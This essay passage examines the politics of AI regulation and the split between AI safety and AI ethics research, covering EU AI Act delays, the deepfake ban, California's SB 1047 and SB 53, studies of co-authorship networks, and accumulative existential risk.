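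The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless someone significantly changes its design afterwards. The journalist Joana Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could stay outside the duties indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2030 to comply. The delay therefore gives companies a reason to sell high-risk systems before the duties begin.

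### Why Europe delayed its rules

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich also thought the original date practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. Some governments weren't ready either. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, says that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator for the Act in December 2026, 15 months after the deadline, and that another eleven countries had made only temporary appointments.

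Lobbying is the other main explanation. TRT World mentions pressure from European and American technology firms and concerns from Washington. Joana Soares cites an analysis by two campaign groups which found that 69 per cent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations. These figures show who had access but not whether it changed the outcome. A reasonable guess is that the missing standards made some delay unavoidable and that lobbying affected its length and whether anyone closed the gap for older systems.

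In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) criticizes the delay from the opposite side. She argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU should have fixed the rules instead of only postponing them. But she also notes that supporters of the delay talked about "simplification" and protecting Europe's competitiveness, which are the concerns of people who want more AI sooner.

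Fear of extinction doesn't explain this history well. Negotiators agreed on the package in May 2026, before the summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation, so the alarm of that autumn can't have caused it. Earlier warnings did reach Brussels. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in *AI going rogue?* that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement's warning to the European Parliament in 2023, and that Yoshua Bengio, who shares that fear, became chair of a working group on the code of practice for general-purpose models. This is decent evidence that the warnings influenced the rules for those models, but not that they delayed the rules for hiring software, which had different obstacles and opponents.

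Critics could argue that the warnings had an indirect effect. *Nature*'s editors said that tales of an all-powerful machine make nations compete to build it, and Europe's worry about competitiveness might partly result from these tales. But a government could also decide to compete because of advertisements that promise enormous economic growth. Historians could check ministers' papers to see whether officials who wanted the delay cited superintelligence or just cheaper American software.

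Limited staff could also have played a part. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers, as Stéphanie De Smedt explains in *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026). If the office's managers moved staff from work on high-risk systems to work on general-purpose models because they feared a catastrophe, that would be the kind of displacement critics describe, and the office's staffing records would show it.

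### The victims legislators listened to

The same package that delayed the high-risk duties banned AI tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban followed international outrage over Grok, the chatbot on X, which had briefly let people generate such pictures, including fake images of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) cites a German study that linked 50 members of the European Parliament to deepfake pornography.

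Some of the victims were colleagues of the legislators who wrote the law. Rejected job applicants seldom have such connections, and often don't know that software rejected them. These facts explain the different treatment of the two harms at least as well as concern about extinction does. The law also shows that legislators can act on a present harm while warnings of catastrophe are in the news.

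Enforcing the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes is harder than passing it. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, and that on its first day the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps. Nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU that day. Women targeted through these sites need investigators with time for their complaints more than they need another law.

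### California and Washington

The critics' best American example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that came from people who feared catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, helped draft it. The bill would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Critics cited by Bareis and colleagues say such bills steer American debate towards speculative threats.

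Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after strong opposition from the technology industry. A milder successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Fear of catastrophe therefore did lead to legislation, but California's legislators have also worked on present harms, including employers' use of software to sack people without a human decision. To show that catastrophic risk displaced this work, a critic would need to identify a bill on present harms that failed because its sponsors or their staff were busy with SB 1047.

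Bareis and colleagues also say that the ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. They seem to have mistaken accelerationists for people who fear extinction, since Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cost lives. Their main findings come from a review of 81 academic papers about existential risk, but their claim about American policy appears in the introduction and doesn't rest on that review.

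Both explanations could apply to the White House accord of September 2026. Technology executives signed voluntary standards during a wave of extinction warnings, so the warnings may well have influenced the timing. But voluntary standards suit companies that want to avoid binding rules. Most people who fear extinction want far stricter rules, and could share Gebru's objection to self-regulation.

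### Who gets asked

More than 100 signatories, including unions and campaign groups, complained in an open letter that Britain's 2023 summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Their complaint is about representation, and it would stand even if every warning given at the summit were correct. Swoboda and colleagues reply to a similar charge about the extinction statement by noting that academics, politicians, philanthropists and civil society figures signed it as well as executives. That is true, but people who sign a statement have already accepted its priorities, while a delegate at a summit can try to change them.

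Industry also seems to be overrepresented in discussions of AI that are not about existential risk. Bram Vranken, who campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Joana Soares about a European Commission consultation on ordinary AI regulation with 11 or 12 participants, all but one of them from industry. Industry's share was larger there than among the signatories of the extinction statement.

Bender's complaint about how journalists decide who counts as an expert has the same target. She told Prospect that "many different kinds of expertise" are needed to counter the technology companies' growing power. She is right that Hinton's knowledge of neural networks doesn't make him an authority on housing benefit or policing. By the same reasoning, a benefits lawyer isn't an authority on whether an agent can copy itself to another computer. An interviewer could ask either of them what evidence supports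 a claim and how the claim relates to their own work, but the BBC presenter responded to Hinton's estimate with "Wow. Oh my god" and asked neither question.

Even if journalists and officials in rich countries consulted every critic there, they would leave out most of the world. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that poorer countries end up with AI systems and rules designed elsewhere. They use the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term *hermeneutical injustice* for cases in which society lacks the shared concepts to understand what a marginalised group goes through. A chatbot that brings foreign expectations of women into an African community could do harm that no American test of bias is designed to detect.

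They want international agreement on which harms and benefits matter, and on procedures that let poorer countries take part in setting the rules. They argue from principle and don't measure who is absent from which meetings. The argument also applies to laws on present harms, because people in Nairobi may find a European definition of fairness as foreign as a Californian theory of superintelligence.

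### How rarely the two groups work together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the division between safety and ethics researchers. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then recorded which researchers with at least two of these papers had written together.

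About 83 per cent of the collaborations were between researchers on the same side, safety or ethics. The share was 73.5 per cent among collaborations involving safety researchers and 68.2 per cent among those involving ethics researchers. The overall share is higher because collaborations between the two sides count towards both sides' totals but only once towards the overall total.

Those three percentages are almost exactly consistent if there are only two groups of authors. But Roytburg and Miller classify 51 per cent of these researchers in a third, mixed group, whose papers contain keywords from both subjects. They must have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one of the two groups. Either way, the 83 per cent figure probably makes the field look more divided than it is.

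They also report that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two sides, and conclude that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of the concentration arises because a few scientists have very many co-authors. Only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5 per cent after shuffling, which is a better sign of division.

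Co-authorship is also a narrow measure, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. Two researchers may read each other's work without writing a paper together, and the data exclude journals, company reports and preprints.

Their count of papers is better evidence about displacement than their network is. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. Safety research has not crowded ethics out of these conferences, although ethics might have grown faster without it. Most work on "safety" also isn't about extinction.

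### Safety without extinction

The evidence for that last point comes from *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which reviewed 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, and sorted the dangers they addressed into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning data that are faulty or unlike what a system was trained on. For instance, a program that reads X-rays may fail on a blurred image, and a safer one would flag the image for a doctor. The rarest type was undesirable behaviour, which includes whether a system would let people correct it.

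Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that tying safety to existential risk puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the extinction story resist safety measures in general. The third effect is politically dangerous because a legislator who doesn't believe in superintelligent AI may vote against a testing requirement that would have caught a faulty sepsis tool.

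The review's method favoured a broad picture of the field. Its search terms included words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so it was bound to find many papers on noisy data. It also left out the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place, and its search ended in November 2023. The review shows that a great deal of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it does not measure what share of today's researchers are motivated by concern about extinction.

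### Harms that accumulate

Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to join the two agendas more closely in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In the usual story, which she calls *decisive*, a very powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe. In her alternative, which she calls *accumulative*, smaller harms weaken the institutions people rely on until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

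AI could help cause a crisis without being superintelligent. Suppose fake videos have led people to distrust the news, automation has left many families without savings, and attacks by AI agents have made online banking unreliable. Then a large bank fails. The government says deposits are safe, but few people believe it, and the panic spreads to hospitals and food suppliers that can't pay their bills.

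Hinton told CNN in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his. If Kasirzadeh is right, Hinton can't assume that, because disinformation and surveillance could also contribute to an existential catastrophe. Gebru could accept Kasirzadeh's account without believing that AI will become superintelligent.

The claim that harms from AI could build up to a collapse needs more evidence. Societies have recovered from wars, famines and banking crises, so its supporters have to show that these harms would build up faster than people can repair the damage. Kasirzadeh says that working out the critical thresholds is beyond the scope of her paper, but without them almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse.

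The account might also rank present harms in a way their victims would dislike. Robert Williams's wrongful arrest after a false match was a serious injustice, but it would be a low priority if officials protected people only from harms that weaken whole societies. He deserved protection from it whether or not it contributed to a larger harm.

### Shared demands and reasons to refuse them

Bristow and colleagues find that both communities want stronger regulation and impact assessments, and that both doubt technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. An independent auditor with access to a model could test both whether it shows racial bias and whether it will help with a cyberattack. Roytburg and Miller go further and suggest a single benchmark that a model passes only if it resists misuse and treats different groups fairly. They also suggest tracing biased outputs to their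 source with the tools the alignment community uses to study a model's internal workings.

People who agree on testing and liability in principle can still disagree on the details. SB 1047 included both, but only for catastrophic harm, so a woman who lost a job because of biased software could not have used it to sue. If the two sides campaign for "liability", they have to agree on who can sue.

Some critics reject any alliance with alignment researchers. They warned about algorithmic harm for years, and some lost jobs over it, while companies later spent money on alignment. According to Bristow and colleagues, they also object that alignment research helps the companies doing the damage recruit staff, and that alignment researchers have dismissed bias as a "pet issue". A joint campaign could lend respectability to claims that the critics consider baseless. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science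 policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that people who regulate for "a future fantasy" will "lose sight of where the real power lies".

Members of the alignment community also complain that critics answer their arguments with insults, and that working only on present harms could be futile if a much larger disaster is coming. Both sides can keep their views and still support the same bill, just as a trade union and an insurance company can both back a fire safety law while disagreeing about most other things.

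Critics have most reason to fear the bargaining that follows when a joint bill runs into opposition. Its sponsors usually have to give something up, and the partner with less money and fewer allies in government is likely to lose its clauses first. The two sides could publicly agree beforehand that neither will support the bill if either its rules on bias or its rules on dangerous models are removed. An alignment group's refusal to sign would confirm the critics' suspicions, but they would have a reason to work again with a group that signed and kept its word.
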